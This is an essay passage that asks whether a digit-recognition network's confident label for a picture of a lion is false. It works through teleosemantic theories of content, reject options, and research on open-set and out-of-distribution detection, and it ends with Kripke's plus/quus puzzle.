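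The lion's label is similar. On the conditional reading, "6" is not false, but the network gives 6 a probability of 0.999 and 5 a probability of 0.0009, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. The training data would support those odds only if the digits in it that resemble this picture were nearly always 6s and hardly ever 5s, but none of the digits look like a lion. About a tenth of the training digits are 6s, so without other evidence, a reasonable confidence in 6 would be about 10%, which is what Dupont had hoped to see for the chicken.

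The network may be responding to a closed loop low in the picture, made by the lion's haunches. Such a loop may be a reliable sign of a 6, but the data show this only for handwritten digits. A partial test would be to train the network again from different random starting numbers. If the new network is just as accurate on digits but labels the same lion a 3 with high confidence, the data can't have supported both answers at 99.9%. If the two networks agree, that is weaker evidence that the data support the answer, because both could have learned the same unsupported response.

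The usual way to check confidence is to count how many labels are correct. Among pictures that get a confidence of 99.9%, about 999 in 1,000 should be. Nobody can do this check for lions, since no digit is a correct label for a lion. The conditional probability of a 6, given that the picture is a digit, is also undefined for someone who can plainly see a lion, because its formula divides by the probability that the picture is a digit, which for them is zero. The complaint against the 0.999 is therefore that the training data give no reason for it, since there is no true figure for lions that it could differ from.

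Anyone who defends the network by saying that its 0.999 for the lion doesn't measure confidence must say the same about its 0.999 for a clearly written 6. In that case, a bank could not use the score to decide which cheques a clerk should check by hand.

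## How a device's function sets its standard of correctness

A network's output of 6 refers to a digit only if something outside the arithmetic connects the two. Philosophers have looked for a similar connection between brain states and the things people think about, and many look for it in function. On their view, a state gets its meaning from the job that it, or the system that produces it, is there to do, and that job also determines when the state is wrong.

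A device's job can set a standard even for inputs that nobody built the device to accept. So judging the recognizer by its job may not support the argument from the task, even though that argument is also based on the recognizer's job.

### Why "6" does not mean "6 or lion"

To misrepresent something is to represent it as being a way that it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. An older version of the entry explains why, using the example of a brain state that stands only for cats. Applying that state to a dog has to count as a mistake, because otherwise it would stand for dogs too.

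Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The target, the thing you are representing, is the paper, and the content is "cat". You are wrong because the two don't match. When the recognizer labels the lion, the target is the picture of the lion, and the dispute is about the content of "6".

The simplest theory of content is that a state means whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, pointed out that this makes mistakes impossible. If a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat, the theory implies that her belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", and so she is right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a worse case for the theory, in which a blow to the head might cause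 the state that means "dog". No one would accept that the state therefore means blows to the head.

On this theory, if a recognizer returns 6 for both handwritten 6s and the lion, its output means "6 or lion", which is true of the lion. But if it also returns 6 for a badly written 8, the output means "6, lion or badly written 8", which is true of the 8. The theory therefore rules out errors about digits as well as errors about lions, as does treating the output as a bare number.

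Limiting the meaning to reliable causes doesn't help, because mistakes can be reliable too. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins gives the example of someone who regularly takes shrews for mice and is wrong every time. Mendelovici (2012) raises a similar problem about colour in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. If nothing were really coloured, our experiences of colour would all be wrong in the same way, and theories that tie content to what a state tracks have trouble allowing for this. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so it repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct answers.

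Fodor's own solution starts from the fact that shrews make people think "mouse" only because they look like mice. If mice didn't trigger the thought, shrews wouldn't either. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone could learn to tell shrews apart and still recognize mice. So the thought means "mouse", and its link to shrews is a by-product. The same reasoning would presumably apply to the lion. It gets a "6" only because it shares some feature with handwritten 6s, and an engineer could train the network to stop labeling lions as 6s without making it worse at reading digits. "6" would then mean 6, and the label on the lion would be false.

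*Covariance II* objects that Fodor has to imagine two different changes to get this result. Suppose the shared feature is a closed loop low in the picture. If the loop no longer led to "6", both the handwritten 6s and the lion would lose their label. If the network learned to tell lions from 6s, only the lion would lose its label. Fodor needs the first change to show that the lion depends on the 6s, and the second to show that the 6s don't depend on the lion. It is hard to see why this choice of changes should explain what "6" means.

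The chapter also describes a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice have become so rare that children learn to catch them by practising on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has trained only on shrews and has never seen a mouse, but the state she has acquired still means "mouse", because the training is for catching mice. If this is right, what a state means can depend on what the training was for, even if the training included no examples of what the state represents.

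### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) makes a similar point with a much simpler device, the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine, which is built to accept US quarters and reject other things. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. Some slugs (worthless discs) also put it into Q, and occasionally a good quarter doesn't. Physics explains equally well why the tester accepts a slug and why it accepts a quarter. Dennett concludes that only the intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the tester make it a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters or slugs. Without those intentions, no occurrence of Q would be a mistake.

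Now someone moves the tester to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. A coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines couldn't distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The same coins therefore put the tester into the same state as before, but different acceptances count as mistakes. In Panama the US quarter is a kind of slug, as the quarter-balboa was in the United States.

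Dennett imagines that the tester arrives in Panama with a counter that has reached 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, and that nobody resets the counter. When the tester accepts its first quarter-balboa, it could be detecting the coin correctly or mistaking it for a US quarter, as if from habit. Dennett follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in arguing that the answer depends on whether anyone selected the tester for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is already its proper function, the effect for which someone selected, designed or kept it. Its first acceptance is therefore correct, whatever the counter shows. If the tester reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones count as correct once people notice that it is useful and start using it to detect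 quarter-balboas.

Giving a digit recognizer a new job could likewise make "6" the right answer for a lion. Suppose a zoo finds that an old digit recognizer returns 6 for all of its lions and other digits for its other animals, and installs it at the lion house for that reason. "6" now means that there is a lion, so the network makes an error if it returns 6 for a handwritten 6 held up to the camera. The network's numbers haven't changed, so we can't tell from them whether "6" is false of a lion. If a bank uses the same network to read cheques, a misread digit is still an error there, regardless of how the zoo uses the network.

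Fodor dismissed the coin tester as irrelevant to the mind as soon as Dennett mentioned it. Fodor was siding with John Searle, who holds that artefacts have only "derived intentionality", meaning that they are about things only because of the people who make and use them, while human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett illustrates the disagreement with Jones, who travels to a planet of "schmorses", animals that look just like horses. When Jones sees one, he might mistakenly believe that it is a horse or correctly believe that it is a schmorse. Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no more of a fact here than with the coin tester.

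Dennett argues for this with a science-fiction story. You want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to carry and protect you until 2401. It has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which may go against your interests. If no artefact has more than derived intentionality, neither does the robot, however clever it is. But people, as Richard Dawkins describes them, are also survival machines, which natural selection has built for their genes. So their intentionality is derived too.

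Nanay (2006) replies in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that this argument depends on the controversial claim that natural selection explains why organisms have their traits. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates organisms and doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits. Suppose a useful trait appears in a mother by mutation, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her child has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if the uncle had lived. Karen Neander answers that selection does explain traits when changes build up over generations. Whoever is right about evolution, Sober's objection doesn't apply to a neural network, because training adjusts the numbers in that same network and so explains why it has them.

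The dispute over minds has limited bearing on the lion case. Both sides agree that the coin tester has a standard of correctness and that people supply it. They may disagree about whether its mistakes are literally mistakes, a word that Dennett puts in scare quotes. Someone on Searle's side could insist that a digit recognizer never literally errs and that only the people who rely on it do. But that objection would apply to a misread 8 as much as to the lion.

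### Bacteria that swim the wrong way

Fred Dretske wanted an example of "nature's way of making a mistake", an error that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. In 1986 he used a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, and is poisoned by oxygen. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field dips downward, so, as *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* explains, a bacterium that follows the field north eventually reaches the mud and avoids the oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, such bacteria swim south, which also takes them down. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would swim north, up into the oxygen, and die. Holding a bar magnet nearby can have the same effect.

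The bacterium's magnets have misrepresented the world if their direction represents where the safe water is, but not if it represents magnetic north, at least after the change of hemisphere, since they do point north. A bar magnet would cause an error in a detector of the Earth's north, but not in a detector of whatever magnetic field is nearby. The magnets' function doesn't seem to settle whether they represent safe water or north, because they help the bacterium find safe water by indicating north. Dretske concluded that this was not yet a clear case of error.

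Real bacteria don't all behave like the ones in the example. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a notice from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes a New England bacterium that swims south in response to high oxygen levels. If swimming north doesn't always lead to safety, even in the Northern Hemisphere, biologists have to find out what the response does for each kind of bacterium before anyone can say what it is for.

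The same choice of interpretation arises for digit recognizers. The network receives only brightness values, so it can detect a digit only through a pattern of pixels, much as the bacterium can detect safe water only through a magnetic field. Suppose the lion's haunches form the sort of loop that usually leads to "6". The label is true of the lion picture if "6" represents the loop, but false if it represents the digit.

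On the first option, it is hard to say which patterns "6" represents. If it represents every pattern for which the network returns 6, the network can never be wrong, even when it misreads an 8. If it represents only the patterns people make when they write a 6, the definition depends on the digit again. Some 8s are also so badly written that they match another person's 6 almost pixel for pixel. A bank wants to know what the customer wrote, and by that standard labelling such an 8 as a 6 is an error, though a forgivable one. Anyone who wants to count ordinary misreadings as errors therefore has a good reason to say that the network's output is about digits, though this leaves the conditional reading open.

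Dretske's solution relied on learning. He argued that an animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs, so its state must represent the thing rather than the signs. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies. Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between a learning period, when the meaning is still forming, and a later period when mistakes are possible, and he doubted that anything marks it.

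A digit recognizer's training has a fairly clear end, because an engineer stops it and freezes the parameters. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker here than for animals. Loewer's is stronger, because the recognizer can't learn any new sign of a 6 after training, and the patterns that lead to "6" form an enormous but closed list.

Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it from the moment of its creation. Nanay notes that denying that a computer's intentionality is derived has become more promising, since some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines. Digit recognizers are not a good example of such independence from people, because they learn from labels that people supply. If someone had swapped the labels for 6 and 9, a network would have learned just as readily to return 6 for every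 9.

### What a frog's signal means

Philosophers have tested theories of function mostly on the frog. When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, its visual system produces a signal that makes its tongue shoot out. In nature these things are usually food, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. The main theories disagree about whether the signal is false when it is triggered by a pellet.

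In Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on what uses the signal. One part of an animal produces the signal and another part, the consumer, acts on it. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led natural selection to preserve it. (Producer and consumer can also be separate animals, as when a beaver slaps the water with its tail to signal danger and others dive for cover.) The mechanism that moves the frog's tongue is there to feed the frog, and it can do so only when the signal coincides with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here", and it is false of the pellet. For the bacterium, the theory gives safe water as the content, even though, as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out, the oxygen plays no part in turning the magnets.

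The digit recognizer's consumer is whatever acts on the label, such as a system that pays out cheques. That system pays the right amount because the input is normally a written 6 when the label is "6". So the label "6" means that the input is a written 6, which is false when the input is a lion.

In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau also looks to a signal's effects, using the example of vervet monkeys. Vervets have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down. A call is true when the response it prompts would help them survive. If a vervet gives the leopard call when it sees a lion, and running up a tree is also the right response to a lion, then the call is true and "leopard" was too narrow a translation. The same reasoning doesn't make "6" a correct label for a lion in a cheque reader, because paying out six dollars is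 not a sensible response to a lion.

A defender of the recognizer could use a gap in Millikan's theory. The frog also needs oxygen and gravity for its tongue to bring in food, but its signal surely doesn't mean that the air contains oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal belong to its content. Oxygen is present whether or not the frog's signal occurs, while food usually isn't. But the pictures that a bank's digit recognizer receives normally show digits, whichever label it returns. That makes "this picture shows a digit" look like a background condition, which would fail for a lion in the cheque reader just as the oxygen condition would fail for a frog in a room without air. The condition specific to "6" is that the digit is a 6 and not one of the other nine.

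I find this the best case that a theory of function offers for the conditional reading, though it isn't conclusive.

 "This picture shows a 6" is also specific to the label "6", and a picture can't show a 6 without showing a digit.

On Neander's theory, a sensory signal represents the kind of cause that the system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye can't respond to whether something is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favoured frogs for doing that. It favoured frogs whose eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, so the signal means that such a thing is present. On this theory, the signal is true of the pellet. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs.

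Neander developed the theory for senses shaped by natural selection, so applying it to a trained network extends it. Training favoured responses to shapes on a page, which suggests that the output "6" means roughly "here is a 6-shaped mark". On that reading, the label is false of most lions but true of an 8 that somebody wrote in the shape of a 6.

Nicholas Shea's theory gives learning a larger role. Shea uses the term "task functions" for outcomes that meet two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have a history that explains why the system keeps producing it, such as natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival. Deliberate design can replace that history. An internal state then gets its content from the relation to the world, often a correlation,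 that helps explain the system's success.

A digit recognizer fits this description well. It returns the right digit for many styles of handwriting, and training kept the adjustments that helped it do so. Its success depends on the correlation between "6" and written 6s, so "6" means 6 and is false of the lion. Unlike Millikan's theory, Shea's doesn't need a separate consumer, such as a bank, to reach this verdict. But that correlation is among digits, so a defender can again say that "6" only distinguishes 6s from other digits. Shea's theory doesn't obviously rule this out.

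All three theories make a device's history matter. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by accident. On the standard versions of these theories, Swampman has no beliefs, which many people find incredible. The equivalent would be a network whose random starting numbers happened to match those of a trained recognizer. It would label every picture in the same way, but even calling an 8 a 6 would not be an error until someone put the network to use, which is much easier to accept than the claim that Swampman has no beliefs.

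None of the theories has won general agreement. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that thirty years of work have not produced a satisfactory answer to the question of what exactly the frog's signal means. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any available account can pick out contents as precise as those we assume thoughts have. Dennett responds that when the evidence supports more than one account of what something is for, there is no further fact to find. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often unclear what natural selection selected for, but argues that this unclarity is local and leaves most contents fixed within narrow limits.

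On nearly every account, a digit recognizer's function makes "6" false of a handwritten 8. But its function may not settle whether "6" means "this is a 6" or "if this is a digit, it is a 6". Dennett describes a tribe that has only ever used the word "glug" for methane, or marsh gas. When they call acetylene "glug" too, nothing in their past use settles whether they are wrong. Similarly, a recognizer's history with digits could leave it unsettled whether labeling a lion "6" is an error.

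### Detectors and sorters

A device can be wrong about things it wasn't built for. Nobody built the coin tester to accept slugs, and calling a slug any kind of coin would be wrong. Accepting one is an error because the tester's job is to tell quarters from other things. Dennett notes that no tester is foolproof and that guarding against rare slugs may cost more than it saves. Accepting a slug is still an error even if preventing it would be too expensive, or if the engineers knew about such slugs and did nothing.

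So even if people built the recognizer for digits and never considered lions, its job could still set a standard for lions. The third premise of the argument from the task, that the task gives no correct answer for a lion, needs better support than the fact that the recognizer wasn't built for lions.

The slug doesn't refute the task-relative view itself, because under the tester's task another output, rejecting the slug, was correct. The tester is a detector, so it has one response for when its target is present and another for when it is absent. The frog is a detector too, since it can keep its tongue in its mouth. Many animals also have a detector for patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. Valentino Braitenberg explained this by pointing out that in nature such patterns usually come from another animal facing the viewer. If the detector is there to reveal that something is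 watching, it gives a false alarm when a church front sets it off, and the correct response would have been no alarm.

The digit recognizer sorts every input into one of its classes and has no option for "none of these". It resembles the machine that a bank uses to sort coins by size into tubes. If someone puts in a metal washer the size of a nickel, it will end up in the nickel tube, and the total on the display will be five cents too high. That total is false, but the machine hasn't malfunctioned, if a malfunction is a failure to do what it is supposed to do when people use it properly. The clerk would more likely blame whoever put the washer in than the machine.

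A digit recognizer differs from a set of ten detectors, one for each digit, because it must pick a digit for every image, and no digit is correct for a lion. It can indicate that a handwritten 5 is not a 6 by labeling it "5", but for a lion every other label is just as false as "6". Suppose an engineer instead uses the same digits to train ten separate networks, each of which outputs yes or no to a question such as "Is this a 6?" For the lion, all ten should output no, and a yes from the sixes network would be an error on either view, just like accepting the slug.

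Engineers can turn a sorter into a detector by adding a reject option, an output by which the classifier declines to give a label. But a device's outputs don't always match its job, because a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. Likewise, a coin tester with a jammed reject chute accepts everything, but its job is still to reject slugs, so every slug it accepts is an error. The digit recognizer was built without a reject option, which is some evidence that rejecting lions was not part of its job, though makers sometimes leave out a part that the job requires.

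## Whether a classifier's task includes saying "none of these"

A digit recognizer has no output for a picture without a digit, but engineers can add a "none of these" output. If the task makes that the correct answer for a lion, then labelling the lion 6 is an error even on the task-relative view. The oldest kind of reject option doesn't meet this condition, because it gives declining to answer a small penalty and never counts it as correct.

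### A price for declining

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave a rule for when a classifier should decline. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs d, perhaps the price of having a clerk look at the picture. If the most probable label has probability p, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p. Declining is cheaper when

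d < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 − d.

With d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. A scrawl that gets 0.55 for "4" and 0.45 for "9" falls below the threshold and goes to the clerk. The lion gets 0.999 for "6", so its expected loss seems to be only 0.001, and the classifier labels it a 6.

The calculation fails for the lion because 1 − p is the chance of a wrong label only if one of the ten labels is right. The ten probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "not a digit". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which engineers rarely have. But even probabilities that were perfectly accurate for digits would not help here. The rule needs the probability that the label is correct, which is

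P(digit) × P(6 given digit),

and softmax supplies only the second factor. With the eleventh score of 20 from the earlier example, P(digit) is about 0.0003. The product is then about 0.0003 too, and Chow's rule sends the lion to the clerk.

Declining under this rule also doesn't mean that the picture shows no digit. The scrawl is a 4 or a 9, and the classifier declines because a guess between them is too likely to be wrong. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of later work, sums up the difference as "uncertain is not unknown".

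### Making "unknown" an answer

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues distinguish classification, which assumes a given set of classes, from recognition, which involves a few known classes and a great many unknown things. They write that in recognition, "labeling something new, novel, or unknown should always be a valid outcome". By these definitions, a digit recognizer does only classification, despite its name.

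They measure how far a problem is from plain classification by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

The target classes are the ones the program has to identify. For a digit recognizer tested only on digits, there are 10 training classes, 10 target classes and 10 testing classes, so the openness is 0. Adding lions to the test makes 11 testing classes and raises the openness to 2.4%. Adding 1,000 kinds of non-digit raises it to 86%.

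Scheirer and colleagues explain the error with a classifier that separates dogs from other known animals with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that lands there gets the label "dog". They therefore penalize a classifier in training for the share of its "dog" region that lies far from known examples. Their program adds a second, parallel boundary, and only inputs between the two count as dogs. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set*, applied the idea to neural networks by adding a layer that estimates the probability that an input is unknown.

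Research on out-of-distribution detection usually leaves the classifier unchanged and computes a score for each input, rejecting those that score too low. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested six methods for rejecting inputs. One of them, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses the largest softmax probability as the score. Chow's rule uses the same number, so this method has the same weakness. At a threshold of 0.9, between 74.3% and 88.9% of Dupont's clothing images would still have received a digit.

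### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for the most common kind of network, no confidence threshold can reject every input that isn't a digit. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If you multiply all of an input's values by a growing factor, the set of numbers the network replaces with zero changes only finitely many times. After the last change, each digit's score is a straight-line function of that factor. Except in rare cases, one line has a greater slope than all the others, so that digit's lead grows without limit and the network's confidence in it approaches 100%.

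Softmax turns that growing lead into near-certainty. If the top digit is ahead of each of the other nine by α, its probability is

1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−α)),

which is 0.23 for α = 1, 0.94 for α = 5 and 0.9996 for α = 10. The network has seen nothing like these inputs, yet its confidence approaches 1.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the lion, because no pixel can be brighter than white, which limits how far a picture can be from the digits. Hein and colleagues tested pictures within that limit. They brightened random noise, typically by a factor of only 1.5, until their digit network was 99.9% confident. After they cut the values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the pictures.

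Ordinary photographs gave a less alarming result. The same network's average confidence was 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on clothing and 0.492 on small grey photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of digits, only 0.3% of the photographs passed, compared with 37.4% of the letters. It may be right to accept some of the letters, since a handwritten O can be indistinguishable from a 0. This network would probably have rejected most lions, although Dupont's network labelled the chicken with 99.9% confidence.

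Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give all ten digits equal probability on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its average confidence on the photographs fell to 0.101, almost exactly the 10% that Dupont had hoped for, while its error rate on digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. Its average confidence on letters was still 0.752. This training teaches the network to respond to some inputs that aren't digits with equal probabilities, but the program still returns whichever digit is slightly ahead. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the possible answers and proves that it dominates the original ones far from the data.

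### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detection now works well for things that look nothing like the known classes and badly for things that resemble them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested EVA-02, the accurate ImageNet classifier mentioned earlier, with 21 detection methods, each set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best method wrongly accepted 1.2% of photographs in a collection of plants, 16.9% in NINCO (a collection that researchers had checked for stray ImageNet classes), and 65.0% in a new collection of 655 photographs.

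The 655 photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, under the official label "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 photographs that an earlier relabelling had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Their annotators checked each one using image searches and AI-written descriptions. They found that 962 did show one of the classes and couldn't decide about another 980, which left the 655. Of the 474 that earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 did show one. Counts of off-task photographs in ImageNet, such as the 3.8% from Volkov and colleagues, are therefore less certain than they look.

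One possible reason for the 65.0% is that these photographs come from the same searches as the rest of ImageNet. A method tested on another collection can succeed by detecting differences in how people gathered the pictures, but here there are none. The photographs had also fooled the people who first labelled them, and more than half show a close relative of the official class, so resemblance may explain much of the difficulty.

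Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. When the best model compared each picture only with the names of the 1,000 classes, it accepted 71.8% of the 655 photographs. The figure fell to 51.3% when they added about 19,600 names of similar things, generated by a language model, and to 6.0% when they supplied the names of what the photographs actually show. The model could evidently tell a barb from an electric ray once "barb" was among the options. Much of the remaining difficulty is listing the other things a picture might show, and nobody can list them all.

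Not every vision-language method does as well as EVA-02 on the easier collections. The one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 60.9% of NINCO. Another technique is to train the network on sample outsiders, but its success varies widely between collections. *AOE* (2026) reports results for networks trained this way to classify small photographs into 100 kinds. The score is the chance that a familiar picture ranks above an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. The networks scored 99.9% when the unfamiliar pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but only 76.7% for another such collection, CIFAR-10, and 80.7% for MNIST digits. The MNIST test is the reverse of the lion's case, because it shows digits to a photograph classifier, and that problem is not yet solved.

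### What a detection method should catch

Researchers disagree about what they want to detect. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines the aim as finding inputs for which no label on the list could be right. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes also allow corrupted pictures of familiar things as test cases. Guérin and colleagues think the aim should be to catch wrong outputs, whatever input causes them. A digit recognizer trained on handwriting would have to catch different inputs under each aim.

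| Input and output | Unfamiliar source? | No correct digit? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8 labelled 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Printed 6 labelled 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Printed 6 labelled 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lion labelled 6 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Rejecting everything from an unfamiliar source discards correct answers, such as the printed 6 labelled 6. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening a set of photographs cut a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect filter for unfamiliar sources would discard all the brightened photographs, even though the network labelled about four in five of them correctly.

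Such a filter also misses the network's mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by using the known source of each picture. When the unfamiliar pictures showed classes the network had no label for, the filter still let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs did relatively poorly at finding errors. A bank loses money on every misread digit, so Guérin and colleagues' aim of catching errors suits it better than catching unfamiliar inputs.

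Their definition can't settle the dispute about the lion, though, because it assumes one side's answer. They define a task by a target function that gives every input its true class, even when that class is outside the network's label set. A frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has the true class "frog", so any output is wrong by definition. A defender of the task-relative view would reply that the training task never included "frog" as an answer.

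Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that most methods measure none of the things in the table. Some measure the classifier's uncertainty about which label to give. Others measure how far the picture's features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the scores, are from those of the training pictures. Neither measurement necessarily changes when the input is strange. For example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two, and a dog may happen to have the features of a truck.

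A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced almost the same features for dogs as for cats, and a standard distance measure rated a picture from the trained classes as more familiar than a dog only 53.7% of the time. Across 14 larger models, methods based on the models' scores wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. Low confidence doesn't reliably indicate an unfamiliar picture either, because ImageNet photographs that show several of the listed classes at once also get low confidence.

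The obvious remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. So adding a "none of these" answer is easy, but a network must be trained on the right examples to use it correctly.

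Li and colleagues call the approach fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong in the lion's case. A method that measures the wrong thing can still work when that thing is correlated with the right one, as it evidently was for Hein's grey photographs and for the plants. Their criticism is stronger for a digit recognizer shown letters.

### Counting the lions again

Return to the test with 10,000 digits, 50 of them misread, and 100 lions. Leaving out the lions gave an error rate of 0.50%, and counting each as an error gave 1.49%. Now suppose the recognizer can answer "none of these", and the task makes this correct for lions and incorrect for digits. It gives that answer for 90 of the lions, but also for 100 digits that it would otherwise have read correctly. The errors are the 50 misread digits, the 10 remaining lions and the 100 rejected digits:

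(50 + 10 + 100) / 10,100 = 1.58%.

The target function now has a value for lions, so nobody has to choose a loss for them. The 10 lions labelled as digits are errors in the same sense as an 8 labelled 6.

The error rate rises slightly from 1.49%, even though the recognizer now handles 90 more lions correctly, because rejecting a digit counts as much as misreading one. Under Chow's costs, with 1 for each wrong label and 0.1 for each rejection, the total falls from 150 without the reject option to 60 + 190 × 0.1, or 79, with it. At these rates, the option lowers the total once there are more than about 12 lions for every 10,000 digits. With no lions, it only adds to the total by rejecting 100 digits, although a real reject option would also catch some misread ones.

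### Whether every sorter should be able to decline

An opponent of the task-relative view could say that the digit recognizer should have had a "none of these" option from the start. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data "a minimal requirement for any classifier". If a competent classifier must always be able to decline, then "none of these" is part of the digit recognizer's task even if nobody specified it, and labeling the lion a 6 is an error.

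A classifier's task doesn't always include rejecting inputs that fit none of its classes. Suppose a bank feeds its coin sorter only from bags that a clerk has already checked. A reject chute would add expense and sometimes throw out a worn but genuine coin, so lacking one isn't a defect. Scheirer and colleagues don't require rejection everywhere either. They treat plain classification as a legitimate problem with an openness of zero.

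But few digit recognizers work under such conditions. If a bank's customers photograph their own cheques, some of the pictures will show a thumb, a blank box or the kitchen table. The recognizer's job then plausibly includes rejecting them, unless another program does so first. This would cover lions even if the makers never thought of them, because "none of these" is the right answer for anything that isn't a digit. That is a serious problem for the premise that the task gives no correct answer for a lion, though the premise is still plausible for a recognizer in a closed setting.

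When the job requires rejecting images that aren't digits, the fault may lie with the network or with its specification. If the specification includes a "none of these" answer and the network still labels a lion as a 6, the network has failed and an engineer should retrain it. If the specification lists only the ten digits, the network has met it, and whoever wrote it left out an answer the job requires. That omission is a defect in the recognizer even if it reads every digit correctly and never receives an image of a lion.

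Even if the specification is at fault, the output can still be false. The coin sorter's total was false when someone put in a washer, although the machine had not malfunctioned, and the label "6" for the lion could be false in the same way. A defender can still reply that the output should be read conditionally, but that reply depends on what the output means, and the omission from the specification doesn't support it.

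## Whether training data determine a task

The argument from the task depends on the assumption that training gives a recognizer a task. But training supplies only labelled examples and a loss. These do not determine the task, even for pictures of digits, because many different rules fit the same examples.

Rules that label all 60,000 MNIST training pictures correctly can still disagree about a new picture, such as a 6 printed in an unfamiliar typeface. Ten such rules can give it ten different digits, and for 100 new pictures there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label them. All these rules have a 0–1 loss of zero on the training set, and the loss can't distinguish them on the new pictures either, because nobody has labelled those yet.

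### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem vivid in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case they should have answered 5. Every sum they have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so their past answers can't make 5 a mistake. Kripke accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He asks what makes it true that this person meant addition by "plus".

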